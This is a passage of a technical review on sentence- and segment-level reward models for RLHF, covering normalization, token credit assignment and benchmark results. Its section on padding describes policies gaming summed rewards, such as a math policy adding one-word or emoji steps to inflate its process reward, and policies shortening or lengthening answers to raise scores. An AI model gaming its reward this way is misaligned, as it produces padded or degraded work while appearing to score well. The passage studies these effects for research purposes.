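Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, object to reading a segment's score directly from a left-to-right model. The output at the end of sentence $i$ reflects everything up to that point, so they subtract the output at the end of the previous sentence, much as Wu and colleagues did with toxicity scores:

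$$\hat r_i = r(x, c_1,\dots,c_i) - r(x, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th sentence. A separate segmentation model finds the sentences so that decimal points aren't mistaken for full stops, and a special token marks the end of each sentence.

A plain average of these differences doesn't work because the intermediate outputs cancel. Suppose the outputs for the *Middlemarch* answer are 0 for the prompt alone, −0.1 after the greeting and 1.1 after the second sentence. The sentence scores are then −0.1 and 1.2, and with equal weights of 0.5, the response gets $0.5 \times (-0.1 + 1.2) = 0.55$, which is half of the final output. The loss would therefore train only the final output, scaled by a factor that depends on the number of sentences.

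Qiu and colleagues therefore learn a weight $w_i$ for each sentence and use the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \hat r_i$ in the Bradley-Terry loss. One added layer summarizes the full response, another summarizes the text up to the end of sentence $i$, and a softmax over the similarities between these summaries gives the weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the example gets $-0.02 + 0.96 = 0.94$, so the output after the greeting now affects the total. The labels still constrain only the weighted sum, so they don't determine unique scores for the individual sentences.

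They trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on about 64,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known preferences.

| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 92.3% | 61.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 78.0% |
| Token | 94.7% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Sentence | 95.0% | 61.8% | 77.2% | 88.9% | 80.7% |

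About two thirds of the gain over the whole-response model comes from reasoning, and the gains on difficult chat and safety are below one point.

They then used these models to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with Reinforce++, a policy-gradient method that clips updates like PPO but has no value model. On the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, a DeepSeek-V3 judge preferred the policy trained on sentence rewards to the one trained on whole-response rewards 58.5% of the time, or 51.4% after a correction for length. That 1.4-point lead over an even split is within the sampling error of nearly two points for this many prompts, so most of the original advantage may come from longer answers. The sentence-level policy had a clearer lead over the token-level policy, with a corrected win rate of 62.8%.

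Both the differences and the learned weights helped in an ablation. The version that averaged the raw outputs, which is essentially Yin and colleagues' loss applied to sentences, won only 40.1% of comparisons with the full method. But the ranking was less stable without the special end-of-sentence token. The averaged version then beat the whole-response policy 57.6% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the full method, though correcting for length reversed their order.

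### Can one reward model do the other's job?

Yin and colleagues tested whether a reward model must be trained at the same reward density that PPO uses. They trained Phi-3-mini with each combination of reward model and reward density.

| Reward model trained to score | Rewards in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 18.89% | 1,473 |
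| Whole responses | whole response | 27.05% | 2,164 |
| Whole responses | each segment | 14.39% | 691 |
| Segments | whole response | 27.15% | 2,079 |
| Segments | each segment | 31.05% | 2,257 |

Using a whole-response model to score segments made the policy worse than before PPO and cut its answers to less than half their former length. Nikulkov's near-chance results for half-finished responses help explain the failure, since such a model's scores are mostly noise at the points where PPO now needs a reward. The short answers also suggest that the policy may have scored best by stopping early. Reward models tend to give unfinished text low scores, and if those scores are negative, each additional segment lowers the total.

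Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test, but used the differences between the whole-response model's successive outputs. Before any weighting, these differences add up to the final score minus the prompt's score, so they should not reward stopping early. The resulting policy was still poor. The policy trained with the sentence-level model beat it 76.5% of the time, almost as often as it beat the SFT model (79.1%). The likely cause is noise. Nikulkov found that an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B reward model's outputs at intermediate tokens typically differed from its final output by about 3.7. A gap that large between two finished responses would mean 98% confidence in the better one. Without a value model, this noise directly enters the advantages.

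Yin and colleagues also tested the opposite mismatch, using the average of the segment scores as a single final reward. The win rate was 27.15%, practically the same as the 27.05% from an ordinary whole-response model. Learning to score segments therefore did not noticeably improve the scoring of whole responses, and the rise to 31.05% came from using the scores separately during PPO. That rise could be due to denser feedback or to a different training objective, since PPO adds up rescaled segment scores instead of averaging them.

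## How should segment rewards be normalized?

Yin and colleagues normalize the reward model's segment scores before passing them to PPO, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. On AlpacaEval, the choice of mean and standard deviation affected their results more than switching from whole-response to segment rewards did.

### Why PPO implementations rescale rewards

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so their average level depends partly on chance in training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarization and trained each reward model from four random seeds. Their 2.8-billion-parameter models gave validation summaries an average score of 0.9, but this average varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4. Centering the scores keeps this arbitrary offset from affecting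 the value model's first errors and, through them, the first policy updates.

Implementations choose the zero point in different ways. Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that human-written summaries average zero. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes centering on the SFT model's own responses. Most open-source PPO programs, according to Yin and colleagues, also divide by the standard deviation:

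$$R' = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from a calibration set of scored responses. With one reward per response, subtracting $\mu$ cannot change which response is best, because it shifts every reward by the same amount. Dividing by $\sigma$ changes how strongly the KL penalty weighs against the reward. Maximizing $R/\sigma - \beta\,\text{KL}$ gives the same policy as maximizing $R - \beta\sigma\,\text{KL}$, so $\sigma = 2$ doubles the penalty's weight relative to the raw reward.

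Reports differ on how much rescaling rewards helps. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that normalizing rewards to zero mean and unit variance makes training more stable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO training went much the same with and without reward scaling.

### Why segments need different statistics

Statistics of whole-response scores are calculated from finished text, but most segments end in the middle of a response. For one summary, Huang and colleagues found that a whole-response model's output was 0.65 at the final token but ranged from −7.04 to 0.24 at the earlier tokens they report. Subtracting the mean of final scores from outputs like these would make nearly every segment's reward strongly negative. This may have contributed to the 691-character answers that Yin and colleagues got when they scored segments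 with a whole-response model.

A segment-level reward model has a milder form of the problem. Greetings tend to score low in both good and bad responses. If a trainer subtracts the global mean of all segment rewards, a normal greeting gets a negative reward, and PPO makes greetings less likely. Yin and colleagues expect this to produce an "impolite LM".

### Normalizing by position

Their solution is a location-aware normalizer, which compares each segment with others at a similar point in a response:

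1. Sample 60,000 entries at random from the preference data and score the segments in their responses.
2. Record each segment's relative position $p = t/T$, where $t$ is its place in the response and $T$ is the number of segments. The last segment always has $p = 1$.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each value of $p$.
4. Fit both as linear functions of $\ln p$ with Huber regression, which gives outliers less influence than ordinary least squares:

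$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \ln p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \ln p + b_\sigma$$

5. During PPO, let the policy finish its response, so that $T$ is known, and replace each score $r$ with $(r - \text{Mean}(p))/\text{Std}(p)$.

The logarithm lets the statistics change quickly near the start of a response and slowly later. For the *Middlemarch* answer, suppose the fit gives $\text{Mean}(p) = 0.5 + 0.5\ln p$ and a constant deviation of 0.5. The last column uses a global mean of 0.25 with the same deviation.

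| Segment | $p$ | Raw reward | Mean at $p$ | Location-aware reward | Reward with global mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy to help | 1/3 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| George Eliot wrote that novel | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| published in eight parts | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The greeting's reward is now close to zero because it scores about as well as openings usually do. Dropping it would still raise the total reward from 0.70 to 1.09. The author's name would become the first of two segments, at $p = 1/2$, where the mean is only 0.15, and its reward would rise to 1.29. With the global mean, dropping the greeting would raise the total from 0.70 to 1.40. In this example, normalizing by position cuts the gain by a little under half. It cannot remove the gain because it accounts for a segment's position but not its purpose.

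The published formula sets no lower limit on the fitted standard deviation, so dividing by it can greatly magnify some segments' scores. For example, if $\text{Std}(p)$ were $0.5 + 0.1\ln p$, the first of 100 segments would have a deviation of 0.04, and the division would multiply its centered score by 25, compared with 2 for the last segment.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large a difference was, as it does in GRPO. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore only subtracts the group's mean, and in its diagnostic run this led to faster improvement and a higher peak than subtracting the mean and dividing. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, favors a compromise: subtract the mean of each prompt's group, then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Neither paper tests segments, but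 if greetings hardly differ in quality, dividing by their small standard deviation would give those differences as much influence as the difference between a correct and an incorrect claim.

### How much did the normalizer matter?

Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with four versions of the normalizer.

| Normalizer | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
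|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64% | 2,446 | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| Global mean and deviation | 17.34% | 2,420 | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Statistics of last segments | 20.30% | 2,551 | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Location-aware | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 7.65 |

With any of the first three normalizers, the model trained on segment rewards scored about the same on AlpacaEval as the model before PPO (18.89%), and much lower than the model trained on the ordinary whole-response reward (27.05%). So the advantage of segment rewards in this paper depends on the normalizer.

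A gap of almost 11 points is far larger than the sampling error, which is about two points for a difference between two policies on 805 prompts. The gaps are smaller on the other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the location-aware normalizer scores 2.7 points higher than the global one, which could be due to chance with 500 queries.

The table also gives only one result per normalizer and doesn't show how much results vary across training runs. PPO runs can differ widely. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs earned high rewards, yet a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

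No one seems to have independently replicated the gap yet. Yin and colleagues did not compare normalizers in their own experiments with Phi-3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B. They released their code and models, so repeating the ablation with several seeds should be feasible. The ablation does not include a location-aware mean with a constant deviation, so a repeat could add that run to separate two changes that were made together. The KL coefficient stayed at its default, so the run without normalization probably had a different effective KL penalty from the others.

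### Learned as an average, maximized as a sum

The reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, while PPO maximizes their sum. Adding a constant $c$ to every segment score therefore leaves the preference loss unchanged, but for a response with $m$ segments and an average score of $e$, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_j + c) = m\,(e + c)$$

The constant adds $mc$ to the total, so a positive $c$ favors responses with many segments and a negative $c$ favors responses with few. The earlier comparison between the *Middlemarch* answer and five bland segments scoring 0.3 each shows the effect.

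| Constant added to every score | *Middlemarch* answer, 3 segments | Bland answer, 5 segments |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | **−0.4** | −1.0 |
| 0 | 1.1 | **1.5** |
| +0.5 | 2.6 | **4.0** |

The *Middlemarch* answer's average is 0.07 higher in every row. Its total is higher only when $c$ is below −0.2, and the preference labels provide no information about $c$.

The constant affects the policy's choice between stopping and continuing, because a policy that ends a response gives up $c$ for each segment it would otherwise have written. PPO programs commonly normalize the advantages in each minibatch as well, but this does not remove the effect, because it subtracts the same number from the advantages of stopping and continuing. Huang and colleagues describe an early RLHF program that avoids a similar problem with token rewards. It divides the rewards by their standard deviation but restores their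 mean. Subtracting that mean from every token's reward would have changed each response's total reward in proportion to its length.

Subtracting the mean from each segment score removes the arbitrary constant $c$, because adding $c$ raises the scores and their mean equally. With a mean of 0.25, the two totals become 0.35 and 0.25 before any division, so the *Middlemarch* answer again has the higher total. An extra segment now raises the total only if it scores above the mean.

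### When centering is not enough

Bradley-Terry training compares responses to the same prompt, so the free constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model scores every segment about tax law 0.3 higher than segments about cooking, the higher scores favor longer answers about tax law. Normalizing all prompts with the same statistics, location-aware or not, doesn't remove this offset. Subtracting a mean over several responses to the same prompt would remove it, but Yin and colleagues sample only one response per prompt.

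The calibration data may also be worse than what the policy writes. They include rejected responses, while Phi-3-mini had already been through preference training, and PPO then raises its scores further. When most of the policy's segments score above the calibration mean, adding a segment usually raises the total. In the example, a mean of 0.1 instead of 0.25 would give totals of 0.8 and 1.0, and the bland answer would again score higher.

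This may explain the lengths in the ablation. A curt policy would write less, but all four policies wrote far more than the 1,473 characters of the starting model, and the three weaker normalizers produced the longest answers. If endings score higher than openings, subtracting the last-segment mean should make most rewards negative and shorten the answers, yet that run's answers were the longest of all. (The paper does not count greetings, so the policies may have become less polite as well.)

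The use of relative position creates another length effect. Adding a segment moves every earlier one to a smaller $p$, where the mean is lower if $w_\mu$ is positive. If the earlier raw scores stay the same, the total amount subtracted from a response of $T$ segments grows by only

$$b_\mu - w_\mu\, T \ln\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{T}\right)$$

For the three-segment *Middlemarch* answer, this is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.86 \approx 0.07$. A fourth segment with a raw reward of 0.1 would therefore increase the total, even though 0.1 is well below the average of 0.25. The five bland segments would get a location-aware total of 1.26, compared with 0.70 for the *Middlemarch* answer. These numbers depend on invented coefficients, and Yin and colleagues do not publish the fitted ones. Their location-aware policy wrote the shortest answers of the four, so this effect was probably not the main influence on length.

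### Padding with extra steps

The clearest evidence that policies exploit summed rewards comes from mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on a reward for the correct final answer combined with a process reward model's score for each step. Even useless steps received positive scores, and the policy learned to add more of them. In one solution, it went on to write steps of a single word or an emoji, and the total reward reached 146.42.

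| Reward in PPO | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Plus raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Plus normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Plus normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Normalization delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and Gao and colleagues do not show whether padding also caused the later collapse. Using an average in PPO would not fully solve the problem either. When they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, a length-normalized reward was higher for the repetitive version than for the original.

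Their two remedies, Clip and Delta, limit the total reward directly. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so no step can raise the total. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and these differences add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. The last step gets no score because the final answer determines its reward. Used together, Clip and Delta beat the correct-answer reward by less than one point.

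Clip and Delta are both hard to apply to chat, which usually has no separate reward for a correct answer. With Clip alone, a policy could avoid every penalty by writing almost nothing, and with Delta alone, the total reward would depend only on the opening segment.

### Fixed rewards of +1 and −1

Wu and colleagues' relevance and factuality models don't have the arbitrary constant, because their +1 and −1 have fixed meanings. But the average reward need not be zero, and the paper and its appendices don't mention centering these two rewards. Wu and colleagues only multiply them by weights, and standardize rewards only to plot training curves. The settings that Chen and colleagues later copied do center the completeness score, but each response gets only one such score, so its mean doesn't affect length.

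The factuality model found no error in 74.9% of the SFT model's sentences. With a weight of 0.5, the average factuality reward is therefore $0.5 \times (0.749 - 0.251) \approx 0.25$ per sentence. Adding a sentence raises the expected total whenever that sentence has a better than even chance of passing. Changing the weight changes the size of this incentive but leaves the break-even point at 50%. The relevance model passed 51.3% of sub-sentences, so its average reward is only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.3. These averages fit the earlier ablation, in which answers became much longer without the relevance model and shorter without the factuality model.

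Normalizing the factuality reward with the SFT model's statistics would turn +1 into 0.58 and −1 into −1.73, before weighting. The average reward per sentence would then start at zero, and one error would cancel three correct sentences. But Wu and colleagues' trained policy passed the factuality check on 81.6% of its sentences, which would raise the average to 0.15. The trainer would therefore have to update the statistics as the policy improved to keep the average at zero.

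## How is a segment's reward divided among its tokens?

PPO software expects a reward for every token, but a segment-level reward model gives one score for several tokens. There are three simple rules for passing the score on:

- **Last token.** The segment's final token gets the whole reward, and the others get zero. Wu and colleagues use this rule.
- **Even split.** Each token gets the reward divided by the number of tokens in the segment. Yin and colleagues use this rule as their within-segment interpolation.
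- **Repetition.** Every token gets the full reward.

After location-aware normalization, the three segments of the *Middlemarch* answer have rewards of about −0.1, 1.0 and −0.2.

| Segment | Tokens | Last token | Even split, per token | Repetition, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy to help | 3 | −0.1 on "help" | −0.033 | −0.1 |
| George Eliot wrote that novel | 5 | 1.0 on "novel" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
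| published in eight parts | 4 | −0.2 on "parts" | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Total for the response | 12 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

Repetition multiplies each segment's reward by its length. Suppose the policy pads the key fact from five tokens to eight, "George Eliot wrote the novel that you mention", and its score stays at 1.0. Repetition then raises the total by 3, while the other two rules leave it unchanged. For this reason, *PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to reason in steps before they translate, splits each step's reward evenly among its tokens.

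### Where the KL penalty enters

PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from each token's reward before computing advantages. *VAGEN* (2025), a method for training agents that work with images, applies the penalty at every token, then adds the task reward at the last one. Yin and colleagues normalize the segment scores before combining them with the penalty.

With their KL coefficient of 0.01, the KL penalty is $0.01 \times \log 2 \approx 0.007$ for a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. If all 12 tokens had this penalty, the total would be 0.083, which is 12% of the total reward under the first two rules but only 2% under repetition. Repetition therefore weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, as well as favoring long segments. Normalizing the advantages afterwards doesn't correct this, because each advantage already contains both the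 reward and the penalty.

PAMT makes the KL penalty a separate term in the loss, as many versions of GRPO do. The token rewards then contain no penalty, so rescaling the advantages changes the penalty's relative weight.

### Early and late tokens in a segment

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the rewards add the amounts below directly to the advantages. These amounts exclude the contributions of the value model and the KL penalty.

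| Token | Place in segment | Last token | Even split | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | first of 5 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 3.95 |
| novel | last of 5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| published | first of 4 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.74 |
| parts | last of 4 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

Under the last-token rule, the end of a segment gets slightly more credit or blame than its beginning. Splitting the reward evenly among the tokens gives more to the beginning instead. The total reward from "George" onward includes the segment's whole reward, but the total from "novel" onward includes only a fifth of it, which the reward for the closing detail nearly cancels.

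The advantage subtracts the reward the value model expected, so it depends on how much the choice of token changes the rewards that count toward it. Suppose the policy writes "five" instead of "eight", and this lowers the last segment's reward by 0.8. The change contributes −0.76 to the advantage of "five" under the last-token rule, −0.39 under even splitting and −1.56 under repetition. For "published", two tokens earlier, it contributes −0.69, −0.74 and −2.97. Even splitting and repetition therefore penalize "published" more than "five" for the wrong number.

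The reason is that an advantage counts only rewards from its own token onward. This normally loses nothing, because a choice cannot change rewards that came before it. But a program that splits a reward evenly has to wait until the segment is finished, so "five" also lowers the rewards of "published" and "in". With $\lambda = 1$, the $k$-th token of an $n$-token segment gets only

$$\frac{n-k+1}{n}$$

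of its effect on the segment's reward. The extra blame on "published" averages out over many responses, since the word leads to correct numbers too. The missing blame on the number does not come back. Even splitting therefore suits segments whose first words decide their quality, and it gives weak feedback when the decisive word comes last.

### The ablation

Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with each rule. The last row gives their ordinary whole-response policy for comparison.

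| Rule | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard | Length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 25.98% | 34.53% | 2,666 | 39.1% | 675 | 7.45 |
| Repetition | 26.34% | 23.48% | 1,795 | 23.0% | 512 | 7.42 |
| Even split | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 | 7.65 |
| Whole-response reward | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 | 7.46 |

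Segment rewards beat the whole-response reward on length-controlled win rate only when each segment's reward is split evenly among its tokens. Putting the whole reward on the segment's last token gives the same uncorrected win rate as even splitting, but the answers are 18% longer, so the length correction lowers its score to five points below that of even splitting.

On Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, the last-token rule wins by five points with answers that are 14% longer. So the ranking of these two rules depends on whether the judge preferred the longer answers for their content or for their length. The evidence is clearer against repetition, which has the lowest uncorrected win rate and an Arena-Hard score slightly below the 25.1% the model scored before PPO.

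### Does zero-padding dilute penalties?

Yin and colleagues found that long responses from training typically contained a few very negative segment rewards, which should discourage long answers. They suggest that the zeros in the last-token rule dilute these penalties, making answers too long, and that repetition amplifies them, making answers too short.

Splitting a segment's reward evenly dilutes it across the tokens but does not change the total. If a ten-token segment has a reward of −5, the response's total falls by 5 whether the last token receives the whole reward or each token receives −0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, both rules therefore rank complete responses identically. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun et al., 2024) makes a similar argument for spreading a whole-response reward over its tokens, treating this as a form of reward shaping.

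The two rules can still differ in timing. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the −5 contributes −3.2 to the advantage of the segment's first token under the last-token rule and −4.0 under even splitting. The ratio is the same for every token before the segment, so the last-token rule weakens the penalty on those tokens by about a fifth. Inside the segment, it strengthens the penalty on average, with a mean contribution over the ten tokens of −4.0, compared with −2.4 under even splitting. Positive rewards change in the same proportions, so it is hard to see why these differences would make answers longer.

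Chan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that short delays do little harm. Using PPO, they compared giving the whole reward at the end of the response with spreading the same total evenly across it. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Policy | Reward at the end | Reward spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 | 9.03 |
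| Dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 | 6.44 |

They then forced the movie reviews to be longer, in stages from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, training became increasingly unstable with the reward at the end, but stayed stable with the reward spread evenly. Spreading the reward brought no clear benefit for the shortest reviews, and Yin and colleagues' segments are even shorter, averaging about ten tokens. Delay within a segment is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap on AlpacaEval.

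The value model may matter more. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, its loss was much lower with a dense reward, although they spread that reward according to the reward model's attention, not evenly. Under the last-token rule, the value model has to predict a jump in the remaining reward at every segment boundary, and an extreme score makes the jump larger. Yin and colleagues also clip the value model's loss, which limits how quickly its predictions can adapt.

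The explanation is more convincing for repetition, which turns −5 into a total of −50. But repetition also amplifies the rewards of good segments, so it shortens answers only if bad segments are longer or have more extreme scores. Yin and colleagues don't report how segment length and reward are related. A run that capped very negative rewards would test their explanation directly.

### Adding local rewards without a value model

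A simple way to include finer feedback in GRPO is to add each token's own reward to the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ of response $i$:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \alpha\, r_{i,t}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the local reward. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) adds advantages from marked error spans in this way.

This formula does not add up later rewards as PPO does, so a segment's reward affects only its own tokens. Suppose the *Middlemarch* answer has a whole-response advantage of 0.5 and $\alpha = 1$. With repetition, each token in the greeting gets 0.4, each token in the key fact gets 1.5, and each token in the closing detail gets 0.3. The last-token rule would work badly here, because "novel" would get 1.5 while "George" and "Eliot" stayed at 0.5. Repetition is less risky here than in PPO because no token's advantage contains the inflated total, although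 a long segment still affects the update through more tokens.

The drawback is that an opening segment gets no local credit for leading to a good later segment. The local rewards also need a sensible zero point, because if nearly all of them are positive, the update reinforces nearly everything the policy writes, good or bad.

PAMT also does without a value model but keeps the sum over later rewards. It subtracts the group's average total reward from each token's sum. This baseline is not quite right for late tokens, whose sums include fewer step rewards. If the group's average were 0.7, "parts" would get $-0.05 - 0.7 = -0.75$ before division by the standard deviation, mostly because its sum leaves out the rewards for earlier segments. The effect is probably small in PAMT itself, where every token's sum includes the final reward of about 1.7 and the step rewards average about −0.16.

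### Uneven weights

An even split assumes that every token in a segment matters equally. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much each token matters from a process reward model. A token's influence $I_i$ is the change in its reasoning step's score $R$ if a meaningless padding token replaces it. Computing this exactly would take one run of the model per token, so they approximate all the influences at once from the gradient of the score. Each token's reward is then

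$$r_i = R + \eta\, w_i R, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

where the sum covers the tokens in the step and $\eta$ is 0.5. With $\eta = 0$, this is repetition.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven mathematics tests after ordinary GRPO. Adding repeated step rewards to the advantages raised this to 50.6%, and the uneven weights raised it to 53.8%. The second gain is surprisingly large for such a small change in the rewards. The weights add up to 1, so in a 100-token step they increase the average token's reward by only 0.5%. Even a token with a fifth of the total influence gets 10% more. The result also depends on the replacement token, since accuracy with the end-of-turn token was 50.3%, slightly below repeating the step rewards without weights.

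Shuffling the weights among a response's tokens tests whether it matters which tokens get the larger weights. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) reports this test for its own method, which calculates separate token weights for each of several rewards. Shuffling removed the whole gain over GDPO, so the gain came from giving the right tokens more weight, not merely from uneven weights.

Neither an even split nor the formula above can reward one token and penalize another in the same segment. *S2T-RLHF* has the same limitation across a whole response because it multiplies the response's advantage by non-negative token weights. A good sentence in a bad response therefore still gets a penalty, though perhaps a smaller one. When Wu, Tan and colleagues let tokens that lowered a step's score count negatively, accuracy fell to 52.6%.

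### When local weights damage PPO

In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) weighted tokens by their role. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to call software tools for users who write in Spanish. The model often picks the right tool but fills in an argument in English, such as "gluten-free bread" when the user asked for "pan sin gluten". Only the argument values can contain this error, so the team multiplied the reward on those tokens by 3 and left it unchanged on the rest.

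| Algorithm | Weight on argument tokens | Arguments in the right language | Tool call fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% |
| PPO | 1 | 71.1% | 45.4% |
| PPO | 3 | 50.8% | 25.9% |

In these runs, GRPO compared eight responses to each prompt, while PPO sampled one and normalized advantages across a batch of different prompts. Chauhan and colleagues blame this batch normalization, which they consider sensitive to large rewards on a few tokens.

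For example, suppose a response earns 1.0 if its arguments are in the wrong language and 2.5 if they are in the right one, both outcomes are equally common, and half of the tokens are argument values. With the weight of 3, the argument tokens get 3.0 or 7.5 and the others get 1.0 or 2.5, so the batch average is 3.5. After subtracting this average, an argument in the wrong language gets −0.5 and the tool's name in a fully correct call gets −1.0, so PPO would discourage the correct name more than the wrong argument. If GRPO subtracts the group's average of 1.75 before it applies the weight, wrong arguments get −2.25, right ones get +2.25, and the other tokens get −0.75 or +0.75, so every token is pushed in the right direction.

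A good value model would learn to predict larger rewards on argument tokens, which would correct much of this. However, standard PPO also adds up later rewards, so repeating a positive reward on every token favors longer calls, and the extra weight on argument tokens favors longer arguments.

The comparison doesn't isolate any one of these differences, and GRPO also trained on eight responses per prompt instead of one. The PPO baseline is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives unweighted PPO 72.6% and 58.4% on the two measures, but PPO's language consistency drops by at least 20 points with either baseline. GRPO's gain of 3.7 points is much less certain. The reported percentages imply a test set of about 235 tool-use turns for unweighted GRPO, so the gain amounts to roughly nine turns. Supervised fine-tuning alone, with the best checkpoint chosen on validation data, reached 79.1%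 language consistency and 67.4% fully correct calls, both higher than GRPO with the extra weight.

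## How much do segment rewards improve a chat model?

With all these components in place, Yin and colleagues' segment-level method scored higher than the ordinary whole-response reward on every benchmark and with all three starting models. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 4 to 7 points higher than with the whole-response reward and 1 to 4 points higher than with token-level rewards.

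### The main comparison

Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model and policy for each reward density. The first row for each starting model gives its scores before PPO.

| Starting model | Rewards in PPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard | Length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | none | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 490 | 7.33 |
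| | whole response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 | 7.46 |
| | sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 671 | 7.51 |
| | token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 533 | 7.58 |
| | segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 | 7.65 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | none | 14.93% | 10.19% | 1,271 | 14.5% | 476 | 7.00 |
| | whole response | 19.39% | 14.78% | 1,542 | 19.5% | 524 | 7.26 |
| | token | 22.48% | 19.25% | 1,687 | 23.2% | 525 | 7.43 |
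| | segment | 26.19% | 23.85% | 1,795 | 28.5% | 585 | 7.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 16.31% | 9.50% | 1,221 | 10.4% | 469 | 6.82 |
| | whole response | 21.20% | 20.99% | 2,218 | 18.7% | 513 | 7.11 |
| | token | 23.84% | 20.87% | 1,744 | 26.0% | 622 | 7.13 |
| | segment | 25.11% | 28.57% | 2,264 | 30.4% | 616 | 7.15 |

If whole-response, token and segment rewards were equally good, a method picked in advance would have the highest length-controlled win rate on all three models only one time in 27. Choosing settings on the same benchmarks may have favored the segment method on Phi-3-mini, but it should have helped less on the other two models. So the complete segment method probably beats the two alternatives, at least as Yin and colleagues ran them.

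The size of the advantage is less certain. The sampling error of a difference between two policies is about two points on AlpacaEval and nearly three on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, the gain over the whole-response reward is about twice that error for Phi-3-mini and Llama, and more than three times for Phi-3.1-mini. On Arena-Hard, the gain ranges from 2.7 points for Phi-3-mini, which could be due to chance, to 11.7 for Llama. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so Llama's gain of 0.04 there is very weak evidence of an improvement.

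These error estimates account only for the choice of test prompts. As in the ablations, the paper reports no repeated runs, so a second training run could shift any of these numbers by an unknown amount.

### Sentence and token rewards

Yin and colleagues conclude that sentence and token rewards generally fail to improve on the whole-response reward. Their tables support this only for Phi-3-mini, and not very clearly. With that model, sentence rewards have a lower length-controlled win rate than the whole-response reward but do better on the other three scores, with answers 21% longer on AlpacaEval and 8% longer on Arena-Hard. Token rewards are slightly ahead on length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench and behind on the other two scores.

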